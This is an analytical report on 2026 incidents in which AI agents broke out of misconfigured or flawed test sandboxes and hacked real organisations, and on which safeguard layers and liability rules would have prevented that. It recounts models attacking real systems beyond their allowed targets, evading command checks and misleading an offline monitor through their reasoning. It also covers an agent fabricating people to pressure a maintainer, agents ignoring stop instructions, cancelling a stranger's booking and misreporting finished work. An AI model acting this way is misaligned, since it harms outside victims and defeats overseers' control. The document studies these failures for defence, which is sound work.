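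In the remaining run, the environment shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 possible targets on the internet and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

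Other customers of Irregular had the same problem as Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website through the same kind of misconfiguration, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta gave a similar account of a break-in by one of its models and said Irregular had incorrectly allowed internet access.

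### What each layer would have stopped

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also tested other safeguards on the records of every incident except the January one. The percentages below are the share of the model's actions that each safeguard blocked or flagged.

| Safeguard | Layer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
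|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Sandbox builder | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Classifiers that block hacking | Host | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto-mode check on commands | Host or deployer | Blocked (66%) | Blocked (55%) | Mostly missed (7%) |
| New offline monitor | Host | Missed (about 1%) | Flagged (about 50%) | Flagged |

The first row is Anthropic's judgment, but it is hard to dispute because the models reached their victims through a connection that should not have existed. The other rows come from applying each safeguard to the record of a finished run, so they cannot fully show what the model would have done after being blocked. In a few reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the auto-mode check with simple changes and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

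The host's classifiers would have blocked the test along with the accident, although they look as good as isolation in the table. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic leaves both the classifiers and the auto-mode check out of its hacking tests because they flag so much. Isolation was the only safeguard in the table that could have prevented the harm while letting the model attempt the exercise.

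The auto-mode check let most of the research model's attack through because it had instructions not to block intended exercises, and the attack looked like a normal one. An offline monitor reads records afterwards, so it can at best limit further harm. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the systems as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions, up from about 1 per cent.

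But hiding the reasoning can remove the only evidence of an attack. The monitor caught the research model only because that model eventually wrote that it had done harm. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, would probably have caught all three incidents, using about twice as much compute.

Anthropic has since built live monitors that stop a run when the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that they reliably catch this behaviour but gives no rate. Anthropic built them after the incidents, so they should do well on these cases.

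### The checks that nobody made

Anthropic's July report lists several steps that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The companies could have tested every route to the internet before starting, watched the logs during the runs, and read more of the records afterwards. Anthropic could also have told the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

A rough calculation shows which of these steps were worth their cost. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, about one per 47,000 runs. If each break-in cost its victim $500,000 (an invented figure), the expected harm was about $11 a run. An automated test of the network connection might cost a few cents, so it would easily have been worthwhile, but paying someone $50 to spend an hour reading each record would not have been. Reading every record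 would become worthwhile if models broke into one organisation per 1,000 runs, because the expected harm would then be $500 a run.

Reading a sample takes less work but is unlikely to find such rare events. The three break-ins involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random one per cent sample would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of those six. But testing the network connection once would have revealed the fault, because the connection was presumably open in every run of the affected exercises, whether or not the model used it.

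Irregular argues that monitoring these tests is hard because ordinary tools also flag the legitimate hacking, and because incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These are good reasons not to rely on tools that look for suspicious behaviour, but they are a weaker excuse for missing an open connection, because any traffic to the outside from a test that should be sealed is a fault, whatever the model is doing. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before selling testing services.

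Telling the model which systems it may attack takes almost no effort, but the effect can wear off. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into the record of the Mythos 5 incident shortly before harmful actions. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. These reminders came during an attack already under way. A clear limit set at the start might work better, or its effect might fade over hundreds of turns.

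Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the prohibition is still clear, but the claim of no access becomes false and the model may take the real internet for a simulation.

Giving the model a working way to quit may take just as little effort. Anthropic reran the research model with an instruction that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. The instruction would probably also have helped in January, because that model kept trying to give up. It would have helped less with Mythos 5, which still thought it was making progress.

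### When a tested sandbox fails

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox that the company had tested. The sandbox had no internet access except through an internal service that let the models fetch software packages. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the wider internet.

They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that about 700 agents carried out the attack. According to OpenAI, they obtained limited private data and credentials to the company's messaging system. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped it before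 OpenAI linked it to its own test.

Checking the network settings would not have prevented this, because they were set as OpenAI intended. Other layers might have prevented it. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. When OpenAI later tested the models with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

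OpenAI also missed warnings. One team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the package service, and the security team rebuilt it without realising what the agents had been doing. If the two teams had shared information better, they might have prevented the attack at far less cost than building a stronger sandbox.

The choice of tasks also added to the pressure to cheat. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board during the attack. Dropping them would have shrunk the test by 22 per cent and removed much of the pressure, but a test that contains only solved tasks can't show when a new model can do something earlier models could not. The better precaution is to confirm that each task has a permitted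 solution, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

Closing an open connection is a one-time job that an ordinary engineer can check, but defending against undiscovered flaws is ongoing work that gets harder as models become better at finding them. Builders may have to repeat that work for a stronger model. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, separating its internal networks and using its own models to attack them continuously. Anthropic asks its partners to have each model try to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision, before the real test begins.

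The extra cost can still be worth paying. In the example with 10,000 deployments, the sandbox cost $1 million and prevented $2.8 million of losses when the tool provider was already delaying deletions. Its cost could therefore nearly triple before it exceeded those savings, if the sandbox still prevented as many accidents.

### When the connection is open on purpose

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

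In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases someone's vigilance prevented it rather than a technical barrier. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it, three days after it began.

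GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, about one in five of its 43. This may be partly because some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. AISI had also not told the agents how they could use the internet. Even so, at this rate open access is far more dangerous than one would expect from Anthropic's handful of incidents in 141,006 runs.

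AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The original judgment may have been right, because a weaker model with an open connection might have done little except download tools. Closing the connection would then have made the test less realistic for a small reduction in harm. The same precaution prevents more harm as models become more capable.

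AISI now plans to make testers justify internet access and to control more finely what agents can reach. Allowing only approved download sites would let agents get their tools but not write to strangers. Some risk would remain, because the package service in OpenAI's sandbox was a limited exception of this kind. Each exception keeps the sandbox somewhat realistic but adds a route that the builder has to secure.

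Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says people have wrongly lumped these incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were connected by accident, and AISI's was connected deliberately. In Martin's view, the common failure was a lack of monitoring. That is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general security monitoring did raise the alarm, but nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. Monitoring is also the only precaution that would have been useful in every case, since a network check at AISI would only have found the connection it had made on purpose.

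### Two companies and one missing check

*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article from The Next Web, describes the four Anthropic incidents as a supply-chain problem rather than four separate model failures. Prevention would have taken the least effort in the supply chain, although Anthropic later concluded that its models' recklessness also contributed. The article's description doesn't identify which company in the supply chain should have made the check.

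Irregular has a strong claim to be the cheapest cost avoider. It built the environment, and one fix to it would have protected the tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whereas three developers checking separately would have repeated the same work. But Anthropic knew how capable its unreleased models were, and it had written the instruction about internet access. Either company could have found the contradiction by comparing that instruction with the network. Anthropic says neither knew about the open connection, and Irregular now promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers.

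Each company may have assumed that the other had checked, but a second check would still have been worth making. At $11 a run, 10,000 runs carry about $110,000 of expected harm. Suppose a thorough check costs $1,000, and a company is 95 per cent sure that its partner has already done one. The remaining 5 per cent chance of an open connection carries $5,500 of expected harm, which is more than the check costs. The company should skip the check only if it is more than 99 per cent sure.

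That calculation includes the harm to outsiders, which neither company had to compensate outsiders for until someone made a claim. Both had reputations to protect, but a break-in damages a reputation only if somebody discovers it, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed theirs.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked its partners to verify isolation before every test and to monitor each run live. It admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has gone further and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. This is cheap and effective against another open connection, but it gives up the realism that Irregular considers critical for some tests.

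## What deployers can prevent

AISI acted as a deployer when it gave its test agents internet access, because that determined what the agents could reach while they worked. A business makes similar decisions when it chooses whether to use an agent, what task and permissions to give it, whether it works on live data or a copy, and which actions must wait for a person's approval.

### Product makers set defaults, businesses know the stakes

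The maker of an agent product is also a deployer, but its choices affect all its customers at once. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check of commands the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Customers on those plans got the safeguard without doing anything, except those who had already chosen another setting, which they kept. Companies on the Enterprise plan still had to switch it on themselves.

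The product maker also decides when the agent interrupts its user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several designs. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a whole plan, and later the finished code. OpenAI's Codex can let an agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would go outside it. A small business can choose among the options its product offers but can rarely build a better one.

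The business knows things the product maker doesn't, such as which database is live, whether the backups work, and which mistake would lose a customer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who relies on the automated check for all his own coding but goes back to approving the agent's work himself when it reviews other people's code on his behalf. A default setting can't separate these two cases unless somebody specifies which work affects other people.

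This is often a case of joint care, because somebody must label the live database and the product must act on the label.

### Choosing the task, the permissions and the data

The deployer controls the activity level directly. A model's developer can raise its price, but this discourages harmless tasks along with dangerous ones. Suppose an agent writes a script to reorganise a database, and letting it run the script too would save $100 of an engineer's time. If that adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a $200,000 loss, the expected harm is $200, which exceeds the saving, so the engineer should run the script. If the database holds test data worth $1,000, the expected harm is only $1, so the agent should run it. The developer could receive the same request in both cases, but the deployer can easily tell them apart.

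Permissions limit the damage even when the agent misjudges its task. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and command-line access, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. When OpenClaw runs on someone's own computer, it can by default reach all the files, passwords and services on it. The team instead gave each agent a separate virtual machine, where an owner could grant access to one service at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar.

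One of these agents had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its own email client while trying to protect a secret. The mistake would have been worse on a machine that held its owner's real correspondence. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent with access to a safety researcher's real inbox. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages and did not stop when she told it to. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions whether or not the agent obeyed, but it would also have stopped the agent from tidying the inbox.

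A business can also let the agent work on a copy of its data. This makes a mistaken deletion nearly harmless, provided the agent has no credentials for the original. At PocketOS the agent was working in the test environment, but the token it found also worked on the live one. A copy does little to prevent leaks of private data, because a copied customer record is as private as the original. Invented records avoid that problem, though a program that works on them may still fail on real ones.

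### What human approval is worth

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that, besides approving actions, the developers set limits in advance, planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. But many agent products offer approval as the default safeguard, and each approval takes a person's time.

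Its value over a year is

*V* = *r* × *d* × *L* − *C*.

Here *r* is the share of harmful actions that a person reviews, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches one, and *L* is the loss that harmful actions would cause without review. *C* is the cost of reviewing every action, including harmless ones.

The share *r* is often well below one because people turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled, and 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or chosen not to be asked about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

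The paid testers in Anthropic's study had an average *d* of 13.6 per cent, but it fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Yan measured a much higher rate among people with no software background who supervised a simulated assistant doing a day's errands. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, spending about 8 seconds on each of 18 decisions.

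Suppose a business's agent requests approval for 20,000 actions a year, two of which would each cause a $5,000 loss. *L* is then $10,000. Reviewing all 20,000 actions costs about $2,200 at 8 seconds a decision and $50 an hour.

| What the person reviews | Harmful actions reviewed | Chance of catching one | Loss prevented | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the paid testers' average rate | 100% | 13.6% | $1,360 | $2,200 | −$840 |
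| Everything, at their rate after 50 prompts | 100% | 5% | $500 | $2,200 | −$1,700 |
| Everything, at the rate in Yan's study | 100% | 59.6% | $5,960 | $2,200 | $3,760 |
| 400 selected actions, for a minute each | 90% | 60% | $5,400 | $330 | $5,070 |

The last row is hypothetical and rests on three assumptions: the business can identify the 2 per cent of actions that delete data, spend money or reach outsiders, these include nine in ten of the harmful ones, and an unhurried reviewer does as well as the people in Yan's study. If all three hold, the business prevents four times as much harm as the paid testers would, for about a seventh of the cost.

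The calculation depends on how much each harmful action costs. At $200,000 each, even reviewers who catch only 13.6 per cent of them prevent $54,400 of harm, and the review costs $2,200. But they let through the other $345,600, so approval can be worth its cost and still be a poor safeguard.

The value of human review also depends on what other safeguards are in place. In Anthropic's study, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those 116, or about 5 per cent, well below their overall rate of 13.6 per cent, so the commands the check missed also tended to be harder for people to catch. In the $10,000 example, having people review everything in addition to the check would therefore prevent another $57 of harm. With $200,000 losses it would prevent about $2,300, which barely covers its cost. A business that already uses the check does better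 to reserve people's time for a few high-stakes actions.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product.

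### Why reviewers miss so much

Yan's participants probably did better partly because 7 of the 18 actions they saw went beyond the task, which regularly reminded them that the assistant could overreach. Each paid tester saw only one dangerous command among routine ones. Yan also described every action in plain language, while coding agents often show a command whose effect is hard to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a setup script, where approval permits any code the script contains.

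Approval is not always a mistake. In Yan's study, 88 per cent of those who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 21 per cent let it post publicly that they were travelling. Many people may have welcomed the call, so the share of actions they blocked may understate the share they noticed.

Letting people write their own rules did not help. Yan asked a separate group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, and they had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. These participants felt no less in control than the others.

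People also miss faults in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. In 79 per cent of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a business can't rely on its reviewers to say when they need help.

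Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, but one alarming accident may not keep a team careful for long.

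Reducing the number of prompts may not keep reviewers alert. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models users who pay less attention as a system handles more by itself. In its illustrative example, a person working without AI causes an expected harm of 10 in each situation. A moderately autonomous system needs the person in 60 per cent of situations, but the person is less attentive and the expected harm is 20 each time, for an average of 12 across all situations. A highly autonomous system needs the person in 20 per cent of situations, with an expected harm of 30 each time, for an average of 6. On these figures, moderate automation causes more expected harm than either no automation or high automation.

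Product makers can make some improvements themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could undo the action. That would help reviewers focus on actions they cannot undo. Asking users to approve whole plans may also help, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. However, they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so the difference does not show that they catch more dangerous actions.

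Approval works best when there is little to review and a harmful action is easy to spot. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly let it blog and had not read the post first. Reading each post would have taken a minute or two, and a personal attack is much easier to recognise than a dangerous shell command.

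### What the man in the fitness-class case could have foreseen

Australian media reported the fitness-class case in August 2026, and TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) gives the order of events. The user, identified as Andrew, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book him a class. The agent soon reported a way to reserve places weeks before booking normally opened. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

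The agent replied that it had removed the person in first place as a test. It explained that the system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). When Andrew asked it to reverse the cancellation, it said it could not.

Much of this account rests on the agent's own messages, which are not reliable evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. The agent may have removed nobody. If the account is right, though, what Andrew could have foreseen changed between his first request and his second.

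The first request was an ordinary chore that few people would expect to lead to a search for security flaws. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that in dozens of AI breaches, humans defined the objective and agents improvised the means. A user who sets a harmless objective can't list in advance every means an agent might use.

By the second request, Andrew knew that the agent had found a way past the booking limits, and that request would put him ahead of three other people. A receptionist would probably have refused, but the agent had just shown that it might not. Andrew could have foreseen that someone else would lose out, but probably not that the agent would cancel a stranger's place as an experiment. He worked for a company that sells AI products, so he may have understood the warning better than most users.

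Telling the agent to leave other people's bookings alone would have taken about ten seconds, or 14 cents of labor at $50 an hour. If losing a place costs its holder $20, the instruction is worth giving when it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 0.7 percentage points. A reasonable person would have put the total risk far below 0.7% before the first request, but it was plausibly well above that after the agent's report.

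*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a similar point by analogy with Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable without proof of fault. A user who releases an agent with known dangerous features might be in the keeper's position. But a user whose agent has never behaved dangerously has no way to know that it could, whereas Andrew had at least a hint from his.

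Even so, he was probably not the cheapest cost avoider. The company behind the booking software could have checked that each cancellation came from the person who held the booking. Adding this basic security measure once would protect every member from all agents, and from people too. The maker of the agent software could have required confirmation before any action that affected a third party, one of the controls Yao proposes. Either measure would work even for users who never thought to give the instruction.

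### What a business cannot learn from its own agent

A deployer can easily prevent harm when doing so requires only facts it already knows. It can keep the agent away from the live database, withhold payment cards, or decide that a task is too sensitive to delegate, all without understanding the model.

Hidden dispositions of the model are much harder for deployers to detect. An agent might work well for months and then break a rule the first time it meets an impossible task. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful action in one task out of 10,000. A business that tries it on 300 tasks has a 97 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If all 300 go well, the business can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of such actions is below about 1 per cent.

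A business would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out the behaviour occurring at a rate of one in 10,000. At $1 per trial, that is $30,000 for each business, or $300 million for 10,000 businesses, while a developer could run the trials once for all its customers. The developer can also search for the conditions that bring out the behaviour, as Anthropic did with its faulty exercises, and retrain the model if it finds any. A business can only switch to another model, and it knows no more about how that model tends to behave.

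Tight permissions protect a business from harmful tendencies it has never seen in a model, but only where the agent can do its job without the permissions being withheld. An agent that pays suppliers has to be able to send money, and one that answers customers has to be able to write to them. A daily limit can cap the money lost through bad payments, but no similar limit caps the harm from one badly wrong letter, so the business has to read the letters before they go out or rely on the model.

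Refusing an action may not be enough to stop such an agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit behind those refusals. Users often want the agent to try another route, for example when it can finish without reading a sensitive file. Whether the agent treats a refusal as a limit on its goal or only on one method depends largely on its training, which the business did not do and usually cannot inspect.

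## Making one layer pay

A business that cannot inspect a model's training can still choose between models. If the law makes it pay for the harm its agent does, it has a reason to look for a safer model, and developers may then have a reason to build one. Making one layer pay for harm therefore also changes behavior at the other layers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

### Charging users when they can see how safe a product is

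Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied whether the manufacturer or the buyers should be liable when buyers injure other people while using a product. They found that if the buyers can afford to pay for the harm, the law should hold only the buyers liable.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose an agent built on an ordinary model has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a stranger a $200,000 loss. A safer model would halve that chance but cost its developer $500 more per customer. A liable business that switches to the safer model saves $2,000 a year in expected damages, so it would pay up to that much extra. If the developer charges an extra $1,000, both firms gain. The developer therefore builds the safer model even though it owes the victims nothing. The business also still has a reason to limit the agent's permissions, which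 it might lose if the developer paid for every accident.

This works less well if the business is poor. A business that could pay only $40,000 in damages would save $400 by switching, less than the safer model costs to make. For buyers like this, Hay and Spier recommend that the manufacturer pay the shortfall, which here is $160,000. They warn that this distorts sales if the customers who value the product most are also unusually dangerous or unusually safe, and distorts the product's safety if some customers are richer than others. Charging only the customers may then be the better rule.

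As with Shavell's restaurants, the incentive also fails if buyers can't see how safe the product is. A developer could charge the extra $1,000 for a supposedly safer model and save another $500 by skipping the safety work. Businesses that expect this won't pay extra, so nobody makes the safer model.

### Hidden accuracy and costly checking

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a model of this problem. An expert, such as a doctor, has to choose between a safe option and a risky one that might injure a client. The expert can buy advice from an AI system, and events then happen in this order:

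1. The developer starts from a baseline reliability that everyone knows. It can spend money to raise it, but nobody else sees how much it spends. It then sets a price.
2. The expert sees the price, guesses the reliability and decides whether to buy.
3. The system advises for or against the risky option. When it is reliable, the advice is correct. When it is unreliable, the advice is a coin toss.
4. The expert can pay to check the advice. A check sometimes exposes unreliable advice, and it never wrongly rejects reliable advice.
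5. The expert chooses. If the risky option injures the client, the liable party pays.

Under operator liability, the expert pays. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the expert followed the system's advice.

Operator liability gives the expert the right incentives to check and to choose, because the expert bears both the client's loss and the cost of checking. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes no damages and can't raise its price for an improvement that buyers don't see.

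Holding the developer liable gives it a reason to invest in improvements, since each one reduces the damages it expects to pay. The developer still invests somewhat too little because it ignores what better advice is worth to the expert. Liability also gives an expert who can pass the loss on to the developer less reason to check the advice.

The paper illustrates this with a risky option that is worth 4 to the expert but has a 30 per cent chance of being the wrong choice. If it is wrong, the client loses 20 and the expert loses 4 through damaged reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80 per cent of unreliable advice. The net gain is the benefit of the risky option minus all harm and the costs of checking and investment. These numbers and the paper's formula for the cost of improving the system give the following results.

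| Baseline reliability | Who is liable | Final reliability | Does the expert check? | Chance of injuring the client | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Expert | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Expert | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

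With a mediocre system, operator liability is better because the expert's checks prevent most of the injuries. The two rules do equally well at a baseline of about 65 per cent, and above that developer liability is better. A liable expert stops checking at about 89 per cent, when errors are too rare to be worth looking for. Operator liability then has no advantage, while developer liability still gives the developer a reason to improve the system.

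At 80 per cent, developer liability has the higher net gain even though clients are injured more than twice as often. This is because checking costs money and leads the expert to turn down some risky options that would have gone well. Somebody who cared more about injuries than about net gain could reasonably prefer operator liability here.

De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that, for risky activities like this one, operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads the expert to check the advice. Above some level of baseline reliability, developer liability is always better for these activities. For activities safe enough to be worth doing without any advice, developer liability is better at every level of reliability, because the expert would follow favourable advice without checking it, whoever was liable.

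In the model, experts who care a great deal about their reputations may check the system's advice even when the developer pays the damages. Better checking can then make the developer invest less in improving the system, because a check that catches 80 per cent of unreliable advice removes 80 per cent of what the developer would save in damages by improving it. This is another case of alternative care, since the expert's precaution makes the developer's less useful. But the developer may cut back further than is efficient because it doesn't count the cost to the expert.

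One compromise is to make the developer pay if the expert checked, and the expert pay otherwise. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule produces too much checking, since experts check partly to avoid liability. It also fails with very reliable systems, because experts stop checking them and accept the liability, so the developer again has no reason to invest. Splitting the loss gives both the right incentive, but a weaker one.

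### From expert advice to agents

The basic conflict also applies well to agents. Businesses could hardly have known that Anthropic had left its early alignment environments out of Mythos 5's training, and they could not have paid extra for a version that included them. Anthropic can't see which of its customers keep a working backup.

But the model's detection rate is much too high for agents. The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, although Yan's participants did better. At 13.6 per cent and the same cost per check, a liable expert would check only at baselines between 36 and 46 per cent, rather than between 14 and 89 per cent. At any higher baseline, developer liability would be better, so weak human review strengthens the case for it.

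However, a deployer can do much more than check. It can withhold a password, give the agent a copy of the data or cap its spending, and these limits work however reliable the AI model is. In the theoretical model, operator liability is useless once the expert stops checking. With agents, liability would still give deployers a reason to set limits, so the case for it should hold for longer as AI models improve.

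The timing also differs. The expert hears the advice before deciding, so the safe option is always available. PocketOS had no chance to decide, because the agent found the token and deleted the volume without proposing it to anyone. A deployer makes its main decision earlier, when it chooses what to delegate and which permissions to grant. Liability can influence that decision, but the deployer knows less at that point about what the agent will do.

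The effect of a liability rule also depends on who suffers the loss. De Chiara and colleagues point out that if the operator bears all the harm, having no liability rule gives the same result as operator liability. PocketOS already had every reason to protect its own working time and reputation. It had less reason to protect the people at the rental counters, and a liability rule could change that.

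An agent's safety may become easier to see. Gray Swan's tracker lets a business compare how often different models cheat. De Chiara and colleagues also show that if accuracy is fully visible, operator liability leads the developer to invest the right amount, a result that agrees with Hay and Spier. A public score brings agents closer to that case. But it covers only the behaviour somebody tested, and a developer that uses its score to sell has a reason to train for the score.

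The model probably underestimates how much a developer would do to prevent harm it doesn't have to pay for, because it covers only one sale. Real developers sell to the same customers again and can lose them after a public accident. Anthropic froze its training environments for a month without a court order. Reputation gives developers less incentive to prevent mistakes that never become public or that customers blame on themselves.

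Tool providers can also hide how safe their services are, a problem that a model with only a developer and an operator leaves out. If PocketOS had been liable, it would have paid something for a cloud service that delayed deletions by its agent. But it might have thought it already had one, since Railway's dashboard did delay deletions. Holding deployers liable rewards a tool provider only for protections that deployers know about and understand.

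### How a safety floor can lower safety

A government can require a minimum level of safety instead of charging firms for harm. This is regulation rather than liability, because a firm has to meet the standard whether or not an accident happens. Regulation raises the same question about what the other layers do.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two firms, a generalist and a specialist. The generalist builds a general-purpose system and raises its safety from zero to *b*₀. The specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety from *b*₀ to a final level, *b*₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

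In a simple case, revenue is 4*b*₁, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. Their payoffs are

*U*_G = 2*b*₁ − *b*₀² and *U*_D = 2*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

The specialist moves last, so we solve for its choice first. Another unit of safety brings it 2 and costs it 2(*b*₁ − *b*₀), so it adds exactly 1 to the safety level it receives. The generalist can predict this, so it knows that each unit it contributes raises final safety by one unit. Another unit brings the generalist 2 and costs it 2*b*₀, so it chooses *b*₀ = 1. Final safety is 2, and each firm earns 3.

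Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. The generalist can now contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement. Starting from zero, the specialist spends 1.6², or 2.56, to reach 1.6 and earns 3.2 in revenue, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.64. The generalist earns 3.2 without spending anything, which is more than the 3 it earned before, but safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

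The generalist got away with this only because the floor guarantees that somebody else will finish the job. Without the floor, a specialist starting from zero would have stopped at 1, leaving the generalist with only 2.

| Floor on generalist | Floor on specialist | Generalist contributes | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
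| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

With these payoffs, a floor on the specialist changes nothing below 1.5, lowers safety between 1.5 and 2, and raises safety at 2.2. At 2.2, though, the specialist does almost all of the work and makes no profit, while the generalist contributes just enough to stop the specialist from giving up.

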